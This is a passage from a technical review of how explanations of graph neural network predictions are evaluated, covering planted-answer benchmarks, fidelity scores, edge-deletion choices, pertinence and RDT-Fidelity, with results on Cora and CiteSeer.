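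This argument is partly circular, because the only evidence of which rule a model learned comes from the explainers under test, and they sometimes disagree. On a dataset of grids and houses, the scores for integrated gradients suggested that the GIN counted links (1.000 against 0.834 for the planted answer), while those for class activation mapping suggested that it used the planted patterns (0.903 against 0.847). But anyone can confirm that the second rule exists by counting links, without using an explainer.

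An explainer can also match the planted answer when it should not. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built a dataset in which they could control how strongly each planted pattern correlated with a particular kind of surrounding graph. They trained one model on unbiased data and another on data where the surrounding graph strongly predicted the label. PGExplainer returned similar explanations for both models, and these closely matched the planted patterns, so it would have scored well while failing to reveal the bias. Zhao et al. acknowledge that the biased model's true explanation is unknown, so it is unclear how far off PGExplainer was.

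### High scores on an untrained model

A test by Funke and colleagues shows that a match with a planted house can mean little. They trained a three-layer GCN on BA-Community for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and ran the explainers on copies of the model saved during training. For explainers that return soft masks, they took the five most important nodes, since a house has five. Precision is the share of selected nodes that belonged to the planted house. The first column of the table combines the model's accuracy before training with the explainers' precision at epoch 1, when, according to the researchers, the weights were still random.

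| | Start | Epoch 200 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN's accuracy on house nodes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Precision of gradient | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Precision of gradient × input | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Precision of PGM-Explainer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Precision of GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Precision of Zorro (85% threshold) | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The gradient method reached a precision of 0.94 on a model that classified no house nodes correctly. This was higher than its precision on the fully trained model, even though the first model had learned nothing about houses for an explainer to find.

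The shape of the graph probably accounts for much of this. In one example, a house is joined to the rest of the graph by one link, from a middle node to an outside node that has nine links in all. In a three-layer GCN with identity matrices for weights, which involves no learning, the gradient of the roof node's score is between 0.10 and 0.20 for each of the five house nodes, about 0.03 for the outside node, and less than 0.01 for every other node. The five nodes with the largest gradients are exactly the house nodes, because information travels along links and most of the short routes from the roof stay inside the house.

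Zorro's score of zero at the start is more sensible, but it reached 0.92 by epoch 200, when the model still misclassified every house node. By then the model could tell the two communities apart, and the nodes in a house all belong to the same community. Zorro may have been right that the model depended on those nodes, even though the model did not recognize them as a house.

The choice of score can mislead as well. Plain accuracy also gives credit for every node that an explainer correctly leaves out, and the house is a small part of the neighbourhood, so an explanation that selected nothing had an accuracy of 0.84 on BA-Community, better than GNNExplainer's 0.81. The empty explanation scores zero on precision. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) finds common pitfalls in evaluation metrics, in how researchers generate artificial data, and in how they present the final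 explanation.

### The case for planted answers

Faber and colleagues still recommended artificial data, but with better planted answers, because they objected more strongly to the main alternative, which is to delete the explanation and see whether the prediction changes. If either of two patterns is enough for a class and a graph contains both, deleting one changes nothing, although the model may have used it. The edited graph may also be unlike anything in the training data. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three replacement benchmarks: infection, community and saturation, the last of which tests negative evidence.

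Infection is the easiest to defend. Some nodes are infected, and a node's class is its distance from the nearest infected node. Longa and colleagues describe the correct explanation as a path from an infected node to the node being explained. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) still uses this benchmark, but explains only nodes with a single correct path. When there is only one shortest path, a model can hardly get the distance right without using it. High accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence that the model has not learned a shortcut of its own than it is on the houses. Even so, when Longa and colleagues drew individual examples, they found that explanations with fairly high average scores could look quite unlike the correct path.

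In the negative evidence benchmark, some neighbours count for a class and others count against it. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* reports that edge gradients recover the planted answer. GNNExplainer gives zero importance to edges that count against the prediction, so its scores do not distinguish them from irrelevant edges. With two classes, a researcher can find these edges by using GNNExplainer to explain the opposite class. This may not work with more classes, because a model can learn the evidence for each class separately from the evidence against the others.

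Whether GNNExplainer is at fault here depends on whether an explanation should include evidence against the prediction. GNNExplainer looks for a part of the input that preserves the prediction, which doesn't require such evidence. Even a careful benchmark therefore relies on a particular definition of an explanation. The same question arises on Cora when a neighbouring paper on a different topic lowers the predicted topic's score without changing the prediction.

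None of the explainers that Faber and colleagues tested mastered all three benchmarks. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, GNNExplainer had mixed results on them and PGM-Explainer did poorly.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to solve the problem more generally with ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs together with their correct explanations. It makes many small random graphs, each containing a pattern such as a house, and joins them so that every node has between one and a chosen maximum number of patterns within one step. A node's class is its number of patterns within one step, minus one. The standard version combines 1,200 small graphs of about 11 nodes each. Every node has 11 features, four of which are related to its class. The correct explanations cover nodes, edges and features, so one graph can test explainers that return different kinds of output.

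Agarwal and colleagues go too far in describing these answers as unique and free of the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified. A node's class depends on patterns within one step, but their answer key marks every pattern node in the model's neighbourhood, which covers three steps in the standard version. Adding a layer to the model can therefore enlarge the "correct" explanation without changing the rule behind the classes. The model can also use the four informative features as evidence, so it may need less of the structure than the key marks. The claim of uniqueness applies to how the program made the data, and a trained model can still use a different rule.

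ShapeGGen is more convincing as a tool for changing one property of a graph at a time, which nobody can do with Cora. Agarwal and colleagues found that explanations were about 56% more faithful on homophilic graphs than on graphs where linked nodes tend to differ. Cora and CiteSeer are both strongly homophilic, so they may make explainers look better than they would on less homophilic graphs. The experiment needed ShapeGGen to generate the graphs, but it didn't need the planted explanations, because the faithfulness score compares the model's output on the full input with its output on the explanation alone.

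Their scoring method also handles redundancy when every correct answer is known. They measure the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They then compare an explanation with each correct answer and keep the highest score. In the example with four neighbours, any of the six pairs would score 1 instead of losing marks for differing from neighbours 1 and 2. Using the method on Cora would require a complete list of correct explanations for each paper, but not even one correct explanation is known.

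In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reject comparison with ground-truth explanations altogether. They argue that explanations must reflect "the model's behavior, not the oracle", because a model may have learned patterns that differ from the intended reasons for the labels. One of their scores checks whether removing the highest-ranked edges changes the model's output faster than removing edges in random order. Others measure whether repeated runs give the same explanation and how long an explanation takes to produce. Faber and colleagues could agree that explanations should reflect the model's behaviour and still doubt that removing edges measures it properly. For the original Cora and CiteSeer, though, tests on the model are the main option. The alternatives are to alter the graphs so that they contain a planted answer, or to ask people for their reasons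 and accept that the model's may differ.

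## Can an explanation be scored by deleting it or keeping only it?

If an explainer has found what a prediction depended on, deleting those parts of the input should change the prediction, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. Both tests need only the trained model, so researchers can run them on Cora and CiteSeer. The score for deleting is called fidelity+, and the score for keeping is called fidelity−. Yuan, Yu and colleagues gave formulas for both in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), and Amara and colleagues later adapted them.

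### Two scores, each in two versions

Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the topic that the model predicts for paper $i$ from its full neighbourhood. Let $\hat{y}_i^{\setminus S}$ be its prediction after the explanation $S$ is deleted, and $\hat{y}_i^{S}$ its prediction from the explanation alone. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Over $N$ papers, the version that targets the model's prediction is

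$$\text{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\setminus S} = \hat{y}_i\big), \qquad \text{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{S} = \hat{y}_i\big)$$

Each score is the share of predictions that change. A good explanation has a high fidelity+ and a low fidelity−.

The other version targets the paper's true topic $y_i$ and counts changes between right and wrong:

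$$\text{fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\setminus S} = y_i\big)\Big|, \qquad \text{fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{S} = y_i\big)\Big|$$

PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* computes either version. The first is better for testing explanations of why a model chose a topic, because the second ignores a change from one wrong topic to another. Yuan and colleagues also define both scores by the drop in the predicted topic's probability, which captures effects too small to change the prediction.

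Papers define Fid+ and Fid− differently, so readers have to check the definitions in each one. In *GRAFT*, Fid− is the share of accuracy that the model keeps, so higher is better. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the usual two formulas, so that Fid+ is the test that keeps only the explanation. It then combines the scores in the usual way, which, taken literally, would reward explanations that fail both tests. The swap is probably a notation error.

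Amara and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if it produces the original prediction by itself, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. An explanation can easily be one and not the other. In the earlier example of a paper with four "chromosome" neighbours, any two are sufficient but not necessary, and any three are both. The deletion test therefore favours the larger explanation, even though two neighbours are enough.

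### Ten predictions worked through

The table shows ten invented papers. NN stands for Neural Networks, GA for Genetic Algorithms, PM for Probabilistic Methods, RL for Reinforcement Learning and TH for Theory.

| Paper | True topic | Prediction | Explanation deleted | Only explanation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NN | NN | PM | NN |
| 2 | NN | NN | NN | NN |
| 3 | GA | GA | NN | GA |
| 4 | GA | GA | GA | GA |
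| 5 | RL | RL | NN | RL |
| 6 | TH | TH | PM | TH |
| 7 | PM | PM | PM | NN |
| 8 | PM | PM | PM | PM |
| 9 | TH | NN | PM | NN |
| 10 | RL | NN | RL | NN |

Deleting the explanation changes six predictions (papers 1, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10), so fidelity+ is 0.6. Keeping only the explanation changes one (paper 7), so fidelity− is 0.1.

In the true-label version, fidelity+ falls to 0.5, because paper 9 is misclassified both before and after the deletion. Paper 10 still counts as a change, even though the deletion corrects its prediction. Yuan and colleagues' accuracy formula has no absolute value, so when it is applied to the true labels, the correction to paper 10 offsets one of the new errors. The number of correct predictions falls from eight to five, and fidelity+ is 0.3. The same ten predictions can therefore give 0.6, 0.5 or 0.3, depending on the formula.

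To rank explainers by a single number, Amara and colleagues combine the two scores in the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{fid}_-}}$$

With equal weights, which Amara and colleagues used, it reduces to the form in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022). For the ten papers, it gives

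$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 + 0.9} = 0.72$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its inputs is low. An explainer with a fidelity+ of 0.1 and a perfect fidelity− scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55.

The characterization score does not measure the share of explanations that pass both tests, which is 0.6 in the table. If half of an explainer's explanations were necessary but not sufficient and the other half were sufficient but not necessary, the score would be 0.5 even though none passed both tests.

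### Why size has to be fixed

An explainer can always get a perfect fidelity− by keeping the whole neighbourhood, since the model then has everything it had before. In *From Nodes to Narratives*, Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) measured how much an explanation's size matters on a version of Cora that includes the papers' text. They introduced GSPELL, which uses a language model to pick the supporting papers, and compared it with other explainers and two very simple baselines.

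| Explanation | Average number of papers | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 17.9 | 96.5% |
| Random half of the neighbourhood | 18.7 | 93.7% |
| PGExplainer | 9.0 | 82.0% |
| GSPELL | 2.1 | 86.5% |
| Target paper alone | 1.0 | 77.5% |

GNNExplainer's 96.5% is only slightly higher than the 93.7% that a random selection of about the same size preserves. With homophily, a large enough sample of neighbours is usually a fair substitute for all of them.

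The last row also shows the result of the check proposed earlier for edge explainers, running the trained GCN with every link removed. More than three-quarters of the predictions stayed the same. For those papers, an edge explainer can pass the deletion test only if it removes helpful links and leaves misleading ones. The share of unchanged predictions may differ on the standard Cora files, which have word lists instead of text.

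Baghershahi and colleagues also deleted explanations and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random sets of the same size. Deleting GNNExplainer's explanations lowered accuracy by 15.8 points, against 7.8 for random sets. For GSPELL, the losses were 5.8 and 1.2 points. They argue that GSPELL has the better signal-to-noise ratio, and its ratio is higher, at nearly five to one against two to one. But the difference in points is larger for GNNExplainer, at 8.0 against 4.6. GNNExplainer's explanations contain 18 papers and GSPELL's contain two, which is too large a difference in size for either comparison to show which explainer is better.

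Researchers therefore usually set a size limit before they compare explainers. A limit by share, which Yuan and colleagues recommend, keeps the same fraction of every neighbourhood. They define sparsity as the share left out:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right)$$

where $|m_i|$ is the number of selected parts and $|M_i|$ is the number available. If a sparsity of 0.7 is applied to nodes, an explanation can contain two of the seven in a median CiteSeer neighbourhood but 212 of the 708 in a median one from Amazon Computers, which is far too many to read.

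A top-k limit keeps the $k$ highest-scoring parts, whatever the size of the neighbourhood. Amara and colleagues chose this approach, usually with ten edges, because people can take in only a limited amount of information. They rejected a fixed cut-off, such as keeping every edge with a score above 0.5, because some explainers produce many high scores while others rarely produce any.

Ten edges is a high limit for CiteSeer, though. The median neighbourhood there has seven nodes, which can be connected by as few as six edges. For many papers, a ten-edge explanation is the whole neighbourhood, so every explainer returns the same edges and gets the same perfect fidelity−. A limit of two or three edges would distinguish the explainers better.

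### Twelve explainers on ten real graphs

Amara and colleagues applied these scores on a large scale in their 2022 benchmark, GraphFramEx. They trained a GCN on each of ten public graphs: Cora, CiteSeer, the five other public graphs described earlier, and three small sets of university web pages. They chose 100 test nodes per graph and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Three of the explainers (personalised PageRank, random scores and distance from the target node) do not use the model. For explainers that score nodes, each edge's score was the average of its two nodes' scores.

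They scored each explainer in four settings, targeting either the true label or the model's prediction, with either soft or hard masks. Saliency's first place on the real graphs is based on its characterization score averaged over all ten graphs and all four settings. Occlusion came first when the target was the model's prediction and the masks were hard, which is the setting closest to asking why a model chose a topic.

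Most explainers gave sufficient explanations, with a fidelity− close to zero, but few gave necessary ones. Only Saliency, Occlusion and distance reached a fidelity+ above 0.6 in at least one setting. Distance did so even though it ignores the model, probably because information from distant nodes reaches the target only through the links next to it. Removing those links also cuts off the rest of the neighbourhood. A Cora paper has about four links on average, so deleting the ten nearest edges will isolate many papers. A high fidelity+ may therefore show only that an explainer prefers nearby links.

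The average shows rather little about Cora and CiteSeer because they are only two of the ten graphs. The three web-page graphs have at most 251 nodes each, but together they count for more than the two citation graphs. For explanations of the model's predictions, Amara and colleagues found that Occlusion beat Saliency on Wisconsin (a web-page graph), Actor and Facebook. They name no such exception for Cora or CiteSeer.

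Their appendix gives no separate results for CiteSeer, and those for Cora cover only hard masks and true labels. On Cora, fidelity+ was fairly consistent across three kinds of GNN, but fidelity− was not. On fidelity−, saliency did worse with the GCN than with the other two models, integrated gradients did much better with the GIN, and GNNExplainer did well only with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Saliency's overall first place therefore doesn't reflect its weakness at finding sufficient explanations for the GCN, the most common model on Cora.

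### Separate scores for Cora and CiteSeer

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness with different scores. They limited explanations to subgraphs of at most five nodes and compared all the topic probabilities the model gave for the explanation with those it gave for the whole graph. Their keeping score is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. For the deletion score, they removed part of the explanation, measured how much the match changed, and divided by the size of the part removed. Higher is better for both scores. Unlike fidelity+, which starts from the full graph, the deletion score starts from the explanation alone.

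| | Cora, keeping | Cora, deletion | CiteSeer, keeping | CiteSeer, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | −0.196 | 0.240 | −0.051 | 0.114 |
| Gradient | −0.530 | 0.330 | −0.066 | 0.116 |
| GNNExplainer | −0.213 | 0.225 | −0.056 | 0.113 |
| PGExplainer | −0.272 | 0.217 | −0.058 | 0.112 |
| Shapley-based search | −0.256 | 0.615 | −0.068 | 0.178 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | −0.049 | 0.467 | −0.039 | 0.159 |

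On Cora, the gradient method was the worst at reproducing the prediction but better than GNNExplainer at finding links whose removal mattered. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored below random edges on both measures and both graphs, though by very little on CiteSeer. The CiteSeer scores are close, probably because five nodes cover most of a typical neighbourhood whichever explainer picks them. Liu and colleagues' own method does well partly because it searches directly for subgraphs that score highly on these two measures.

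Tan et al. (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, also report separate results for CiteSeer. Their "probability of necessity" is the share of explanations that are necessary, and their "probability of sufficiency" is the share that are sufficient. These equal fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−, respectively, in the version that targets the prediction, and Tan et al. combine them with the same harmonic mean. They used a three-layer GCN and compared their method, CF², with others, including CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for deletions that change the prediction.

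| CiteSeer | Size | Necessary | Sufficient | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, edges | 5.0 | 66.7% | 90.1% | 76.6% |
| CF-GNNExplainer, edges | 2.6 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| CF², edges | 3.2 | 71.0% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GNNExplainer, words | 60.0 | 71.6% | 99.5% | 72.8% as printed |
| CF-GNNExplainer, words | 72.9 | 72.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| CF², words | 62.7 | 74.6% | 95.0% | 83.6% |

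The harmonic mean printed for GNNExplainer on words must be a mistake, because the harmonic mean of 71.6% and 99.5% is 83.3%. With the correction, CF²'s lead over GNNExplainer on words shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.3. CF² also has an advantage in this test because its training objective is built from the same two conditions.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Baghershahi and colleagues. On CiteSeer, deleting about three to five edges changed about two-thirds of predictions, while on Cora, removing every neighbour changed fewer than a quarter. The studies used different graphs, paper features and numbers of layers, and may also have treated a paper's link to itself differently. If a program treats that link as an ordinary edge, deleting it removes the paper's own words, which would make many more explanations look necessary.

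### What deleting a citation means

Even deleting one ordinary link can mean two different operations, which Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* A program can remove the link from the graph and recompute the weights of the remaining links, or it can keep those weights and block only the information passing along the deleted link. The results can differ in a GCN because the weights depend on how many links each paper in the graph has.

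The four-paper chain A–B–C–D shows the difference. The model assigns A to Genetic Algorithms because the word "chromosome" appears in B and C. Suppose an explainer selects the link between B and C. If the program blocks that link but keeps the weights, A scores 0.417 for Neural Networks and 0.340 for Genetic Algorithms. The prediction changes, so the explanation counts as necessary. If the program removes the link and recomputes the weights, A and B are left as a pair in which every weight is one half. Both topics then score exactly 0.500, so whether the explanation counts as necessary depends on how the program breaks ties.

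Di Mauro and colleagues tested the effect on nine datasets of whole graphs, none of them a citation graph. They used integrated gradients to produce two rankings of the edges, one for each kind of deletion, and scored each ranking under both kinds. In nine of the 11 pairings of a dataset with a GCN or an attention network, each ranking scored better under the kind of deletion it was built for. With GINs, which add up messages without such weights, the two kinds of deletion gave the same result, as expected mathematically. PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer blocks messages and keeps the weights, and its rankings scored differently under the two kinds of deletion in seven of the 11 pairings. A benchmark that recomputes the weights may therefore put GNNExplainer at a disadvantage.

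The score also depends on what counts as one deletion. PyTorch Geometric stores each citation link as two directed edges, so a limit of ten edges can mean ten citations or five. Deleting one direction still lets information flow the other way. When Di Mauro and colleagues deleted both directions together, each ranking did better under its own kind of deletion in all 11 combinations.

### Comparing an explanation with random orders

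Nerini and colleagues make the comparison with random selection part of the score. They delete the explainer's edges one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the prediction changes, no edges are left, or they have made 100 deletions. The number of deletions, $K$, is the explanation's effective compactness, and lower is better. After each deletion, they record the model's output for the original prediction. They then repeat the process with the edges in random order, usually 35 to 40 times.

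The pertinence score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has pushed the output lower than a random order has, averaged over the random orders:

$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big(C_{\text{del}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}^{(j)}(k)\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{del}}(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions in the explainer's order, $C_{\text{rand}}^{(j)}(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions in random order $j$, and $R$ is the number of random orders. Suppose the probability of the predicted topic over three deletions is 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 in the explainer's order and 0.80, 0.55 and 0.60 in a random one. The explainer's order gives a lower probability at the first and third steps and the same probability at the second, so it scores two-thirds.

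For words, they replace values instead of deleting them, using values from a typical paper that the model assigns to a different topic. This may keep the input closer to real data than deletion would, though the result can still be unlike anything in the training data.

The benchmark covered eight explainers, with 100 targets for each task and dataset. The node classification results are averages over three graphs (Cora, the artificial BA-Shapes graph and a network of GitHub developers) and two model types (GCNs and attention networks). Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are gradient methods that suppress negative signals. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, and GraphMask learns which messages the model does not need.

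| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Compactness, features | Compactness, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
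| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Input×Gradient is the best or nearly the best on every measure and takes about 0.01 seconds per explanation. Amara and colleagues did not include it in their benchmark. GNNExplainer ranks features well, but its edge score of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 expected from chance and below the minimum of 0.6 that Nerini and colleagues recommend. That score and Liu and colleagues' results are good reason to doubt GNNExplainer's edge rankings on citation graphs, even though deleting its larger explanations did beat random deletion in Baghershahi and colleagues' test.

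A pertinence below 0.5 does not prove that an explainer is worse than chance, because ties count as failures. Ties are unavoidable when a prediction never changes and the neighbourhood has 100 edges or fewer. Every order then ends with all the edges removed, so the last step is always a tie. With four edges, even a perfect ranking can score no more than 0.75. Baghershahi and colleagues found that most Cora predictions stay the same when all their links are removed. If that holds, these ties will lower many of the edge scores on Cora.

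Effective compactness has the opposite problem, because a low score on a sparse graph may reflect a small neighbourhood and not a good explanation. If deleting edges never changes the prediction, the score is the number of edges, up to 100. A paper with three edges whose predicted topic never changes therefore scores 3, which looks better than the 5 of a paper whose predicted topic changes at the fifth deletion.

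The averages also combine very different graphs. GitHub developers have about 12 links each, while papers in this version of Cora have about three. This version has 4,224 links, a fifth fewer than usual, perhaps because the benchmark also includes a link-prediction task that withholds some links. The edge compactness figures, all above 35, probably reflect GitHub more than Cora. In BA-Shapes, a node's only feature is an arbitrary identifier, so a third of the data behind the feature scores has no meaningful features. Input×Gradient's averages of 0.94 and 0.86 are good reasons to try it on Cora, but its scores on Cora alone could differ. CiteSeer was not in the benchmark.

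## How can a score avoid inputs unlike the training data?

Deleting an explanation from the input, or keeping only the explanation, can produce an input unlike the training data. If the prediction then changes, the deleted parts may have been important, or the model may just behave erratically on such inputs. Fidelity+ and fidelity− cannot distinguish these two causes.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2023) shows the problem on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for a molecule is a small group of atoms, which can have as few as two edges, but the model had trained only on whole molecules. When the model received only the accepted explanation for one molecule, its probability for the correct label fell by 0.627. With a deliberately wrong explanation, the probability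 rose by 0.030, so the wrong explanation got the better fidelity−.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found a likely mechanism in the same dataset. When they plotted a GIN's internal representations of whole molecules and of explanations, the explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules. On a graph version of handwritten digits, masks that gave every edge the opposite of its known importance scored best on their form of fidelity−.

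Experiments on Cora can also create inputs that differ from the training data. Cora, unlike CiteSeer, has no isolated papers, so a GCN trained on Cora processes one only after an experimenter deletes a paper's links. Blanking words is probably less of a problem if the model was trained with dropout, which sets random inputs to zero. Blocking the information that passes along a link, instead of deleting the link, doesn't solve the problem because, as Di Mauro and colleagues point out, it can produce internal calculations that never occurred in training.

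### Filling the gaps with random values

Funke and colleagues replace everything outside the explanation with random values, do this many times, and count how often the prediction survives. They call the result RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a sender can compress a signal before the receiver loses too much of it. For an explanation $S$,

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(\Phi(Y_S) = \Phi(X)\big)\big], \qquad Y_S = X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M)$$

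Here $X$ is the word table of the neighbourhood and $\Phi(X)$ is the predicted topic. The mask $M$ is 1 for the entries in the explanation and 0 elsewhere, $Z$ is a table of random values, and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Each random value comes from the same word's column in the full dataset, so a word that occurs in 2% of papers turns up in about 2% of its random entries. Funke and colleagues estimate the average from 100 random tables. The links stay in place, so a researcher can use the score to test an edge explainer only after converting its edge scores to node scores.

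Their four-node model illustrates the effect of the random values. It outputs class 1 if the nodes' numbers sum to at least zero. Suppose the numbers at nodes 1 and 3 sum to 1, node 2 has 1, and a replacement is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 3.

| Explanation | Prediction with zeros elsewhere | RDT-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Preserved | 0.76 |
| Nodes 1 and 3 | Preserved | 0.83 |
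| Nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Preserved | 1.00 |

With nodes 1 and 3 fixed, the prediction stays the same if the two replacements add up to at least −1, which happens in 30 of the 36 combinations. With node 2 fixed as well, the total is 2 before the last replacement, so even a replacement of −2 leaves the total at zero.

The empty explanation scores 0.76 because most random totals are positive. An RDT-Fidelity of 0.8 would therefore be poor for this model but good for one whose empty explanation scores 0.15. This is why Funke and colleagues include the empty explanation in their tests.

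They also define the stability of an explanation with an RDT-Fidelity of $p$ as $1/(1 + p(1-p))$. Stability can't replace RDT-Fidelity, because it is the same for an explanation that preserves the prediction 15% of the time as for one that preserves it 85% of the time.

### How Zorro searches

Finding the best explanation by this score is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Zorro therefore builds its explanation greedily. A paper without any selected words covers no entries in the word table, so Zorro begins by scoring each paper with all words selected and each word with all papers selected. It keeps the best paper or word. If that is a paper, it chooses a word next, and vice versa.

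From then on, Zorro tests the ten remaining papers and ten remaining words with the highest starting scores at each step. It adds whichever gives the highest RDT-Fidelity and stops when the score reaches a threshold, either 0.85 or 0.98 in the main tests. Most of the computation happens at the start. A median Cora neighbourhood has 19 papers and 1,433 words, so scoring all 1,452 candidates with 100 random tables each takes 145,200 runs of the GNN. Each later step takes at most 2,000 runs.

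Funke and colleagues state that Zorro's explanations are guaranteed to reach the threshold, but the guarantee covers only Zorro's own estimate. Zorro stops at the first estimate that is high enough, which will often be too high by chance. On Cora, explanations built to reach 0.98 averaged 0.97 in the final scoring. When Zorro used only ten random tables per estimate, the average fell to 0.88.

### Results on Cora and CiteSeer

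Funke and colleagues explained the predictions of four GNNs for the 300 nodes they sampled from each graph: a GCN, a graph attention network, a GIN and APPNP. APPNP makes predictions from each paper's words and then spreads those predictions along the links. The table gives the results for the GCN. The last two columns show how often the prediction stayed the same when inputs outside the explanation were set to zero.

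| Explainer | Cora, random values | CiteSeer, random values | Cora, zeros | CiteSeer, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro (98% threshold) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Zorro (85% threshold) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| PGExplainer | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
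| Gradient × input | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Empty explanation | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Zorro's first place with random values is expected, since it keeps adding papers and words until it scores well on this measure. Its perfect results with zeros are better evidence, because it does not optimise for that test. The comparison between PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer is also more informative, because neither optimises RDT-Fidelity. They tie on Cora with zeros, but random values lower GNNExplainer's score by 0.18 and PGM-Explainer's by only 0.05.

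The empty explanation scores close to one in seven on Cora and one in six on CiteSeer, about what guessing among the topics would give. The gradient methods score only slightly higher, mostly because their masks are soft. When a mask contains fractions, the formula blends real and random values, so a word with an importance score of 0.1 is nine-tenths noise even if it ranks first.

In an appendix, Funke and colleagues turned the soft masks into hard ones by keeping the top 50% or 30% of the words and nodes.

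| RDT-Fidelity with the GCN | Cora, top half | Cora, top 30% | CiteSeer, top half | CiteSeer, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The plain gradient method now beats GNNExplainer in three of the four columns. Its 0.15 on Cora is mainly a result about soft masks and doesn't prove that gradients fail there. However, the hard masks are very large. Half of Cora's vocabulary is about 716 words, and a random half might also preserve many predictions. The appendix doesn't include random masks of the same size for comparison.

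Results for other models support the worry about inputs unlike the training data. On CiteSeer, Zorro's explanations preserved the GIN's prediction for 97% of random fillings of the remaining input, but in only 91% of cases when it was set to zero. For the graph attention network on Amazon Computers, the figures were 98% and 47%. Some gap is expected because Zorro selects explanations that withstand random values. But an explanation that withstands nearly any random filling should usually withstand zeros too, unless blank inputs themselves disturb the model. The GCN, the most common model on Cora and CiteSeer, shows no such gap on either graph, so blanking the rest of its input may do little harm there.

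### Measuring size by entropy

A fair comparison also needs the size of each explanation, and counting selected parts doesn't work for a soft mask that gives everything some importance. Funke and colleagues use entropy, which measures how widely a mask spreads its importance. They divide each score $m_j$ by the sum of all the scores to get a share $p_j$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

A lower $H$ means a more concentrated explanation. A hard mask that selects $k$ parts has $H = \ln k$, so $e^H$ equals the number of parts selected. For a soft mask, $e^H$ is the effective number of parts. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give $H = 0.64$, which is equivalent to 1.9 equally important parts.

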